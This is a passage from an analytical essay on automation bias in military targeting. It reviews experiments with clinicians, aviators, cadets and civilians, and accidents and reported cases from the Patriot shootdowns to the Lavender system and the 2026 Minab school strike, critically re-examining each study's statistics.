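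In a 2019 follow-up, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students who looked up fewer medicines in the reference were more likely to make prescribing errors. This suggests that making the reference quicker to use could help. But in other experiments they cite, some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. An audit of which screens an operator opened would identify errors made without enough checking, but would miss errors made after the operator had seen the right information.

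### Which work resembles target identification

An analyst who decides whether a vehicle in a satellite image is a missile launcher has a job much like a radiologist's. She examines an ambiguous image that software has already labelled and decides whether to agree. She has no instrument that reliably shows the right answer, and seeing the label first may affect what she notices. The radiologists in Dratsch's study are therefore a closer comparison for the analyst than people who watched a pointer on a gauge.

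The prescribing experiment is relevant to a different military situation, in which better information exists but takes time to find. An officer may be able to check a proposed target against a list of protected sites or recent reports from the ground. The medical students had a drug reference at hand and still followed most of the false alerts. An officer's sources may be less complete than a drug reference, and they may contradict each other.

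The air traffic controllers are the better model for an air-defence crew that watches many tracks while talking on the radio, because such a crew has to notice what the software has missed as well as judge the labels it gives. Unlike soldiers, doctors seldom face deliberate deception. They also often learn later, from tests or the course of a disease, whether they were right. After a strike, nobody may be able to establish what the target was, so military experts may get less practice than doctors in recognising wrong advice.

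### Experts and different levels of accuracy

Almost none of these experiments compared experts whose aids had different levels of accuracy. They compared right advice with wrong advice, or people with an aid and people without one. Such comparisons can show that experts over-rely on advice, but not whether they would be more likely to follow an error from a 99% accurate system than from a 90% accurate one. Metzger and Parasuraman used both a reliable and an imperfect aid, but in separate experiments, and a reliable aid produces no failures for controllers to miss. Lyell and colleagues write that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, but they cite Bailey and Scerbo's laboratory work for this, not their own results.

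*The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026) used the familiar combination of gauges, tracking and fuel management. Flight experts did better than novices on the automated task at every level of automation accuracy, without doing worse on the other tasks. This differs from the earlier finding that pilots and non-pilots became similarly complacent. The experts seem to have maintained their performance with highly accurate automation by putting in more mental effort, which a tired crew might be unable to sustain for a whole shift.

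Experts can catch more automation failures than novices and still be just as affected by the automation's accuracy. Suppose novices catch 60% of failures when automation is moderately accurate and 40% when it is highly accurate, while experts catch 80% and 60%. Both groups lose 20 percentage points when accuracy rises. To show that expertise removes the effect, an experiment would have to find a smaller drop among experts, not just a higher average.

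*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army study of 17 active-duty aviators that also varied accuracy. Each aviator used automation that was 70% accurate in some trials and 90% in others. The longer the aviators left it switched on, the better they performed, but their sense of workload did not fall. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept its prompts when their mental workload was high.

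These measures describe how much the aviators used the automation, not how often they failed to correct its errors. More use could mean more automation-bias errors, or it could mean that the aviators had sensibly handed over work. The study still weakens the idea that accuracy leads to over-reliance mainly by raising trust, because trust ratings did not predict what the aviators did. A commander who surveyed a unit to find out who trusted its software too much might therefore pick the wrong people.

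## Experiments on military tasks and with military participants

Several experiments have varied the accuracy of advice on a military task, but most of their participants were civilians without military training. Experiments with cadets or serving soldiers either did not vary accuracy or, like Ranes and colleagues' study of 17 aviators, measured how much people used automation rather than how often they followed its errors.

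### Choosing a target in ten seconds

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had eighteen people choose targets under time pressure, using software that was right 60% or 80% of the time. One version showed information about the possible attacks without recommending a choice, while three others recommended what to do. At 80% accuracy, the software's errors harmed decisions more in the versions that made recommendations than in the one that only gave information, whereas at 60% accuracy, errors harmed decisions with both kinds.

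A person who receives only information still has to compare the options, and may notice while doing so that something is wrong. A recommendation lets her skip the comparison, and she has more reason to skip it when the software is usually right. Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who can't guarantee accurate recommendations should give users information instead. That advice is harder to apply to target identification, because the label "hostile" is information but works much like a recommendation if a crew has orders to fire on hostile aircraft.

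In a later experiment, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave the same task to a larger group of 100 adults aged 18 to 28 (*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*). A map showed three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six artillery units and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit that should attack it. Only artillery could fire, the enemy had to be within 20 km, the closest pair had priority, and distance to headquarters settled ties. The software recommended a pair, and participants could click a button to see the distances behind the recommendation.

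| Condition, in the order participants met them | Decisions per person | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 50 | 83% |
| Software always right | 50 | 94% |
| Software right 80% of the time | 200 | 89% |

With the imperfect software, people did better than they had alone (83%) and better than if they had accepted every recommendation (80%), so they must have caught many of its errors. Some of the gain over working alone may have come from practice, since everyone worked without software first.

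Participants were less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. If they handled right recommendations as well as they had when the software was always right, they chose correctly in about 69% of the cases with a wrong one. This estimate falls by four percentage points for every point by which they did better than that with right recommendations. The 69% estimate implies that they followed at most 31% of the wrong recommendations. They may have followed fewer, because a person could reject the software's pair and still choose another wrong one from the 18 possible pairs. If people always responded in this way, the software would stop being useful at an accuracy of about 58%, close to the lower level in the 2007 experiment.

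Participants saw 50 correct recommendations before the software made any errors, compared with ten for Dratsch's radiologists. The experimenters had told them only that the software was highly but not perfectly reliable. By the same calculation as for the radiologists, they should have estimated its accuracy at about 98% after those 50 recommendations. Here too, everyone saw the same run, so its effect is unknown. The results are also averaged over 40 wrong recommendations, so a first-failure effect would not be visible.

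The experiment's main purpose was to compare two groups of 50 people with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. The groups did equally well when the software was right, but when it was wrong, one group made significantly more correct decisions. That group had also checked recommendations more often. Later studies have often failed to replicate links between single genes and complex behaviour, so an army shouldn't select operators by this gene. But as with Dratsch's radiologists, differences between people were much easier to see when the advice was wrong.

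### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave different people software of different accuracy and measured how often they accepted its wrong advice. The 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 simulated missions with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. They had up to a minute per mission to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easy they were to detect. The importance of each factor varied by mission. Hazards such as thunderstorms affected a vehicle only if they lay on its route.

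Software recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. It sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated the hazard's effect. The software's information was right in 65% of missions for half the participants and in 90% for the others. The experimenters described the 65% version as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% version as highly reliable but not perfect. Half of each group saw how the software had adjusted its scores for hazards, and the other half saw only the final scores.

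| | 65% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans accepted, with the detailed display | 24% | 35% |
| Average time for a correct decision, both displays | 17.2 seconds | 14.3 seconds |
| Average trust on a scale from 1 to 5, both displays | 2.3 | 3.1 |

With the detailed display, people accepted more wrong plans from the more accurate software. With the simpler display, accuracy made no significant difference, and people accepted 33% of the wrong plans from the 90% version. The effect of accuracy was also not statistically significant when both displays were combined. The difference in accuracy's effect between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that accuracy matters only with a detailed display. Each user of the 90% version also had few errors to catch, because at most 12 missions had faulty information, and Plan A was still the better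 choice in some of those.

People still accepted fewer wrong plans from the 90% version. If every piece of faulty information had led to a wrong plan, people with the detailed display would have accepted about four wrong plans in 120 missions from the 90% version and about ten from the 65% version. They followed wrong advice more often with the 90% version (35% of the time, compared with 24%), but that version made less than a third as many errors.

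Unlike most operators, these participants learned after every mission whether the recommended plan had been right, so missed errors gave them no reason to overestimate the software's accuracy. Users of the 90% version still let through about a third of its wrong plans. They may have rationally chosen to check less to save time, since they made correct decisions about three seconds faster, although they could earn a bonus for good performance. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether participants had looked at the detailed information less or had failed to understand what they saw.

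An earlier experiment with simulated drone swarms, which Gegoff and colleagues review, found a clearer effect. People whose software was 90% accurate accepted more advice without checking it, and more wrong advice, than people whose software was 70% accurate. Of the experiments on military tasks described so far, this one most directly supports the idea that higher accuracy increases over-reliance.

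Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman found what looks like the reverse in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*. To imitate the work of military route planners, they asked people to check plans for sending out delivery trucks. The accuracy of the software that made the plans ranged from 40% to 100%. Participants trusted the software less when it was less accurate, as they should have, but they also checked its plans less successfully when it was imperfect. Frame and colleagues suggest that people started from the wrong plan and did not move far enough from it.

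A simpler possibility is that flawed plans are harder to check, because the person has to find and correct the flaw, whereas a perfect plan only has to be left alone. Even someone who was equally careful with both would probably do worse with the flawed plan. The result is therefore poor evidence that less accurate software makes people less careful, though it better supports the conclusion that appropriate distrust is not enough to correct an error. People who reported more experience of route planning and AI also checked the plans less accurately, so self-reported experience may be a poor guide to who should check the software.

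### Describing an adviser as well tested

In all these simulations, people used the same software many times. Survey experiments can reach far more people, but they usually have to describe an adviser's quality because participants do not have time to learn it from experience. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a second opinion, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as having undergone "extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing.

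People changed their answer 23% of the time. Describing an AI adviser as well tested, rather than still in testing, raised this rate by only 1.7 percentage points. People switched most often when the adviser was a human described as well tested, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI system than for a human.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. Their statistical model predicted that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI would switch answers 20% of the time after AI advice. The predicted rate rose to 25% for people who knew a little and fell to 16% for those with the strongest background. They interpret this as automation bias that peaks among people who know enough about AI to be confident but too little to recognise its limits.

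Switching is not always automation bias, however, since a person who corrects her own mistake after good advice also switches. The survey chose at random whether the advice was right, so many of the switches were probably improvements. The curve therefore shows whose minds the advice changed, but not who was better at telling good advice from bad. The far end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

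### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the survey in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and separated correct advice from incorrect advice. The director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

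Participants first practised on five aircraft without time pressure and learned after each whether they had been right. They then identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, under time pressure. In each round they gave their own answer before they saw any advice. On average, one round in nine had no advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
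| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted share of wrong advice followed | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The rates of 8.3% and 18.2% show how often participants followed the advice when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimated them from 870 rounds with wrong advice, using a model that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI, and background in AI. These rates are about twice as high as the others because the AI was wrong about half the time.

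Predicting how many of a real system's errors operators would accept requires the second pair of rates. Suppose a system labels 1,000 aircraft and gets 50 wrong. If the survey's rates carried over, cadets would follow about four of the wrong labels and civilians about nine. Applying the 3.9% to the 50 errors would give two for the cadets, which is too low because the 3.9% also counts cases where the survey's advice was right. The cadets' rate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 12%, compared with 15% to 21% for civilians.

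Even the civilians' 18% is far below the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed. This may be partly because participants in the survey had already committed to an answer. An operator who sees the software's label next to the aircraft from the start has no earlier answer to defend, so she may follow more wrong labels than these cadets did.

### What the survey counted as rejection

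Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were about equally averse to algorithms, but this depends on how they counted rejected advice. They treated advice as followed only if a participant switched her answer to match it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and then received correct advice had nothing to change, yet they counted her as rejecting the advice. This explains why the rejection numbers are so high. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten.

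The same rule affects the measure of automation bias. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI gave the same wrong answer, she did not switch, so the survey counted her as having correctly rejected bad advice, even though she agreed with the AI and was wrong. Only people whose first answer was right could show automation bias on this measure, and there were more of them among the cadets.

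We can estimate what happened when the advice contradicted a participant's first answer if we assume that the AI was right in exactly half the rounds and that first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%.

| Estimated from the counts above | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, AI wrong: switched to the wrong answer | 10% | 35% |
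| First answer wrong, AI right: kept the wrong answer | 50% | 80% |

On these estimates, cadets gave up fewer right answers than civilians and corrected more wrong ones. The second difference would contradict the conclusion that the two groups were equally averse. The figures are rough, especially the cadets' 50%, which is based on about 60 rounds. Civilians may also have improved after practice. If they were right 65% of the time in the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer in 28% of the relevant cases instead of 35%, and kept a wrong one in 72% instead of 80%.

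Another of the survey's conclusions holds up better. Kahn and colleagues found that in both groups people more often failed to take good advice than accepted bad advice, and the corrected estimates agree. People may simply tend to keep their first answer, whatever they think of algorithms. Across all rounds, cadets switched almost as often for human analysts (6.1%) as for AI systems (6.5%), and the rates for civilians were 11.1% and 12.1%. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparison between groups is more dependable than the rates themselves.)

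### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in warfighting, decision-making and AI makes cadets less prone to automation bias, though they acknowledge that their survey can't prove it. The most obvious alternative explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. A civilian with that accuracy should accept the opinion of any adviser she believes is right more than 52% of the time, while a cadet who is right 77% of the time should switch only if she believes the adviser is right more often than that. Horowitz and Kahn themselves treat automation bias as relying on an algorithm more than its reliability justifies. By that standard, a civilian who accepted wrong advice from a supposedly well-tested system was not necessarily biased.

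However, after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, the odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower for cadets than for civilians. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. If all the civilians had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 22 percentage points, and it was actually 25. Most of the variation in their scores was therefore luck, and adjusting for the scores removes only part of any real difference in skill.

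Skill can also either lower or raise the survey's measure of bias. A skilled participant has more reason to stick with her answer, but she is also more likely to have a right answer that wrong advice can change. The two effects could cancel out, which may be why practice scores did not predict automation bias in the model, so that result doesn't show that skill was unimportant.

The evidence for training in AI specifically is weaker. Cadets averaged 0.41 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for civilians, but in the same model this index did not predict who followed wrong advice. The model was linear, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, in which reliance first rises with AI background and then falls. Even so, the only evidence here for crediting West Point's AI teaching is the difference between cadets and civilians in following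 wrong advice.

The cadets' opinions of AI don't explain much of their reluctance to switch either. They were more excited about AI than civilians were, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. Doubts about AI's accuracy could make cadets reject its advice, but they were just as reluctant to switch when the advice came from a human analyst.

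The groups also differed in sex ratio, with men making up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The cadets all attended West Point, in the United States, while the civilians lived in nine countries. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful decision-makers before their training began. They may also have taken a military identification task more seriously than civilians who answered it as one of many online surveys.

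The three years between the surveys are another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task did not depend on technical knowledge and that most people's understanding of AI had changed little. The aircraft were the same, but the survey measured how people respond to AI advice, and many people first used an AI chatbot during those years. Some will have learned to value such advice and others will have found that some of it was made up, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

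A better test of training would give the task to new cadets in their first week and to final-year cadets in the same month, with enough practice rounds to measure skill properly. If final-year cadets followed wrong advice less often than equally skilled newcomers, training would be a good explanation. Adding students from another selective university would help show whether any improvement came from military training or from three years of higher education.

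### A description is not a track record

Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that cadets' trust was better calibrated.

In this survey, however, advisers described as well tested and those described as still in testing were both right about half the time. The cadets could not have known this, and it is sensible to give more weight to a system that has passed more tests, but only if the description is true. If a manufacturer exaggerated how well it had tested a targeting system, people who paid attention to its claims would be misled more than people who ignored them.

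The survey also doesn't establish whether the better description made cadets accept more wrong advice, because the rates of 8.5% and 4.6% combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. The description helped if the additional switches were mostly corrections, but if they were mostly errors, it produced the over-reliance that people fear from highly accurate systems.

Participants also couldn't learn how accurate the AI was, because they had feedback only in the practice rounds, which had no adviser, and each received AI advice about four or five times. Nobody got used to a long run of correct advice and then saw an error. The explanations based on declining attention, fixed opinions and long watches all depend on such experience, so the survey can't test them and neither supports nor contradicts Kahn and colleagues' claim about higher accuracy.

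The survey also does not measure omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. In air defence, a cadet who rejects a false "hostile" label might still overlook an aircraft that the software did not flag.

### When people ignore "flawless" advice

The US Army has also publicised under-reliance. The Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes an online experiment in which people disagreed with an AI adviser in two-thirds of their decisions, however many errors it made. The full study, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), supports a weaker conclusion, so commanders may still have reason to worry that accurate advice leads to over-reliance.

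The study's 529 participants were online workers, not soldiers, and the task was a game about sharing restaurant bills. In each round, a player and two simulated companions each ordered either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster and split the bill equally. Lobster always gave a player a better result in a single round, but ordering hot dogs could encourage the others to do the same, which left everyone better off. The best choice depended on how the companions reacted, which players had to work out over three games of about 50 rounds each. An AI adviser could recommend a dish, but players saw the recommendation only if they moved the mouse over it.

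Even without deliberate errors, the adviser recommended the best dish in only 78% of rounds, because it had to learn how the companions behaved. Two versions with added errors recommended it in 68% and 60% of rounds. Players chose the best dish in 59% of rounds, so on average they would have gained a good deal by following the most accurate version and almost nothing by following the least accurate.

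Players' choices matched the advice in 33% of rounds by the study's measure, which is strangely low for a choice between only two dishes. A player who never looked at the adviser and chose the best dish 59% of the time would have agreed with the best version of the adviser in about 55% of rounds by chance. Either players deliberately went against the advice, or the study counted rounds in which they never looked at it as disagreement. The second explanation is much more likely. Most of what the Army described as disagreement was therefore probably a failure to consult the adviser, which is weak evidence of how people use advice they have seen.

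In one version of the game, players had to enter their own estimates of the companions' behaviour before they could get a recommendation. These players followed the adviser less when it made more errors. When the adviser worked automatically, its errors had no such effect. Schaffer and colleagues note that players could notice the errors only if they entered the estimates themselves or saw an explanation of the advice. This fits the idea that people respond to the failures they notice rather than to a system's true accuracy.

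Players who said they were familiar with this type of game knew less about it when tested, and played worse. They also reported more trust in the adviser but followed its advice less. Reported trust was a poor guide to behavior, as it was with Ranes's aviators.

The restaurant game's results may differ from the West Point survey's more because of how the advice appeared than because of who received it. Cadets could not avoid seeing the AI's answer, while players of the game had to seek it out. Ranes and colleagues found a related difference among aviators, for whom choosing to switch automation on was more closely linked to prolonged use than accepting a prompt to do so. An officer who has to request recommendations may therefore do so rarely, but rely on them heavily once she starts.

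## Accidents and reports from military operations

People have died in military operations after operators accepted a machine's mistake. It is often hard to tell whether over-reliance was the cause, because investigators can't observe the same crew facing the same situation without the machine.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The software in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and, at its most automatic setting, fires at threats unless a person intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three people. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

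A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* gives the board of inquiry's findings. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed, although it seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

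The Patriot crew made a commission error. Whether they showed automation bias is less clear, since they had little other information and had reason to think a missile was coming at them. A minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft and the failed identification equipment. Only one of the eight, firing doctrine and crew training, directly concerns how readily the crew trusted the software. Another was the battery's "autonomous" operation, without its normal links to headquarters, which gave the crew a poorer picture of the airspace. FlightGlobal (2004) links this to the battery's communications equipment.

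American reviews focused more on how the Army had trained crews to use the system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and that critics faulted the training for relying on rote drills. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to decide whether to fire, and that person approved an attack on a wrongly identified track. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in control had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

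The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, also reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with that of other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and reports that it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

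These findings suggest over-reliance on the software, but much of it was the Army's rather than the crew's. The Patriot crew's doctrine and drills told them to trust the software, whereas Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and still followed wrong directives. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have helped only if they had also had more time or another source to consult.

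### How accurate was Patriot?

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were attacks on friendly aircraft, the figure that most resembles an error rate. Fox News reported that Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft and apparently nine Iraqi missiles, and two out of eleven is 18%. With only eleven engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 52%.

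The 18% also does not measure the software's accuracy. It excludes every friendly aircraft that the software correctly did not flag as a threat, and any wrong classification that a crew refused to act on. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in a million opportunities would be a rate of 0.0002%.

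Neither figure shows how often a missile warning is right, which is what the crew needed to know. Suppose one real anti-radiation missile appears for every 10,000 friendly aircraft, and the software recognises the missile but also mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. It would be right 99.9% of the time, but ten of its eleven missile warnings would be false. The British board thought the criteria should have been narrower, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. This would have reduced false warnings without requiring the crew to change their behaviour.

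Patriot's reputation may have made the warnings seem more trustworthy than they were. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita name its success in the 1991 Gulf War as one reason crews trusted it, though other analysts have disputed how many missiles it destroyed. A system can also be good at hitting missiles but poor at telling them from friendly aircraft. In the 2019 experiment with three displays, people seem to have formed a single opinion of the whole system, and Patriot crews may have done the same.

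### Aegis and the *Vincennes*

The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system has much the same range of settings as Patriot, from manual identification to automatic firing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Navy practice favours human judgment. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working properly.

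The manual advised sending as many aircraft as possible to an unidentified contact, but if time was short and no correct reply came, it concluded that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Distrusting a machine makes people safer only if they have something better to rely on, and a Navy crew following this rule might also have fired on the Tornado, because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed.

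In July 1988, USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Its crew had reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. They present the case as an example of harm caused by a bias against automation.

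The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this account. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a type of transponder code that civilian aircraft use. But military aircraft can send such codes too, and Aegis did not identify the plane as an airliner, so the crew had to work that out from the data. One operator also reported a military code, which may have come from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The investigators thought that stress had contributed, and that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

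The *Vincennes* is a weak example of the reverse of automation bias. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, since the ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit USS *Stark* a year earlier. They evidently misread or misreported correct altitude data, which people can do however much they trust a system. The crew also did not show algorithm aversion, because there was no correct recommendation for them to reject.

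A more recent accident also makes it hard to argue that Navy practice is safer. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American fighters over the Red Sea, hitting one. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that those on board mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed signs that the supposed missile was friendly. The accident is evidence of automation bias only if the equipment misidentified the jet and the crew accepted the identification without enough checking.

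The two services also face different threats. Army guidance justified Patriot's automatic mode by the very short time available to stop a ballistic missile. These accidents suggest that both approaches can fail, but a handful of shootdowns over 36 years can't show which fails more often.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly marks people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Intelligence officers told the magazine in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had approved Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding about 90%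 of the names correct.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently. If that is right, an error rate of 10% applies to leads that analysts still had to investigate, and the number of people wrongly attacked would depend on how many errors the analysts caught. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct without records of what the analysts did with each name.

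If the officers' account is right, their behaviour resembles automation bias, because they accepted a machine's output without properly checking it themselves. But commanders approved the system knowing that about one name in ten was wrong. An officer who follows their procedure may know how reliable the software is and still approve nearly every name, because the procedure gives her no time to find out which names are wrong. In that case, the commanders' decision to accept errors explains her approvals better than her psychology does.

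Suppose a list of 1,000 names has 100 wrong ones, and an hour's research on each name would expose half of the errors. The research would take 1,000 hours and remove 50 people from the list, or one for every 20 hours of work. A commander who knows this and orders 20-second reviews has decided that sparing someone wrongly listed is not worth the delay or 20 hours of an analyst's time. Training officers to distrust the software would change little if they still had only 20 seconds for each name.

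Automation bias would be a better explanation if officers had the time and information to reject a name but still approved it, or if they believed the software was more accurate than it was. The two explanations can overlap. Commanders may have accepted a 10% error rate partly because they expected reviewers to catch the worst mistakes, while the reviewers may have assumed that commanders had already judged the lists good enough.

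### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States used its Maven software to select targets on a much larger scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that the system came from Palantir, ran Anthropic's language model Claude, and helped to generate and prioritise targets. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

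A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not show how long a person spent on each decision, because US Central Command had reviewed targets before the war and many people can review targets at the same time. At half an hour per target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. Over the rest of the month, the average was still about 400 targets a day. Any targets that emerged during the fighting would have left less time for checks. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

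High workload makes over-reliance more plausible, since people in many of the experiments neglected automated tasks when they were busy. Maven's accuracy in the war is not public, so it is impossible to say how many of its errors people followed. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or less harmful. A rise in civilian deaths doesn't show that Maven made targeting worse either, because deaths also depend on how many targets a force attacks and where those targets are.

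On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Keating notes that most of the dead were children. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

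On this account, the military's records had been wrong since years before the war. Old data had also been a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target information was 10 or 20 years old. A planner working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building, so the strike is evidence that AI made people less careful only if its users skipped a check that planners would otherwise have made.

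The case does show why a check needs an independent source. An officer who compared a recommendation with the official database would have found that they agreed, however carefully she looked, so her chance of catching the error (*s* in the rule for when checking is worthwhile) would have been zero. A recent image or a public map might have revealed the school, and some targeting experts want software to make such comparisons automatically. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it remains unclear whether anyone used it for this target.

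Maven's role in the strike is also unresolved. An official inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, when retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

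Even if Petraeus is right, automation bias could still have played a part, because by definition it affects people who make the decision themselves. Investigators would need to establish whether Maven recommended the school as a target, what information it showed with the recommendation, and what the officers who approved the strike looked at. If planners took the building from an old list without Maven's help, automation bias played no part in the strike. If Maven recommended it and officers had recent images but did not open them, the case for automation bias would be strong.

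### A false report about a Chinese ship

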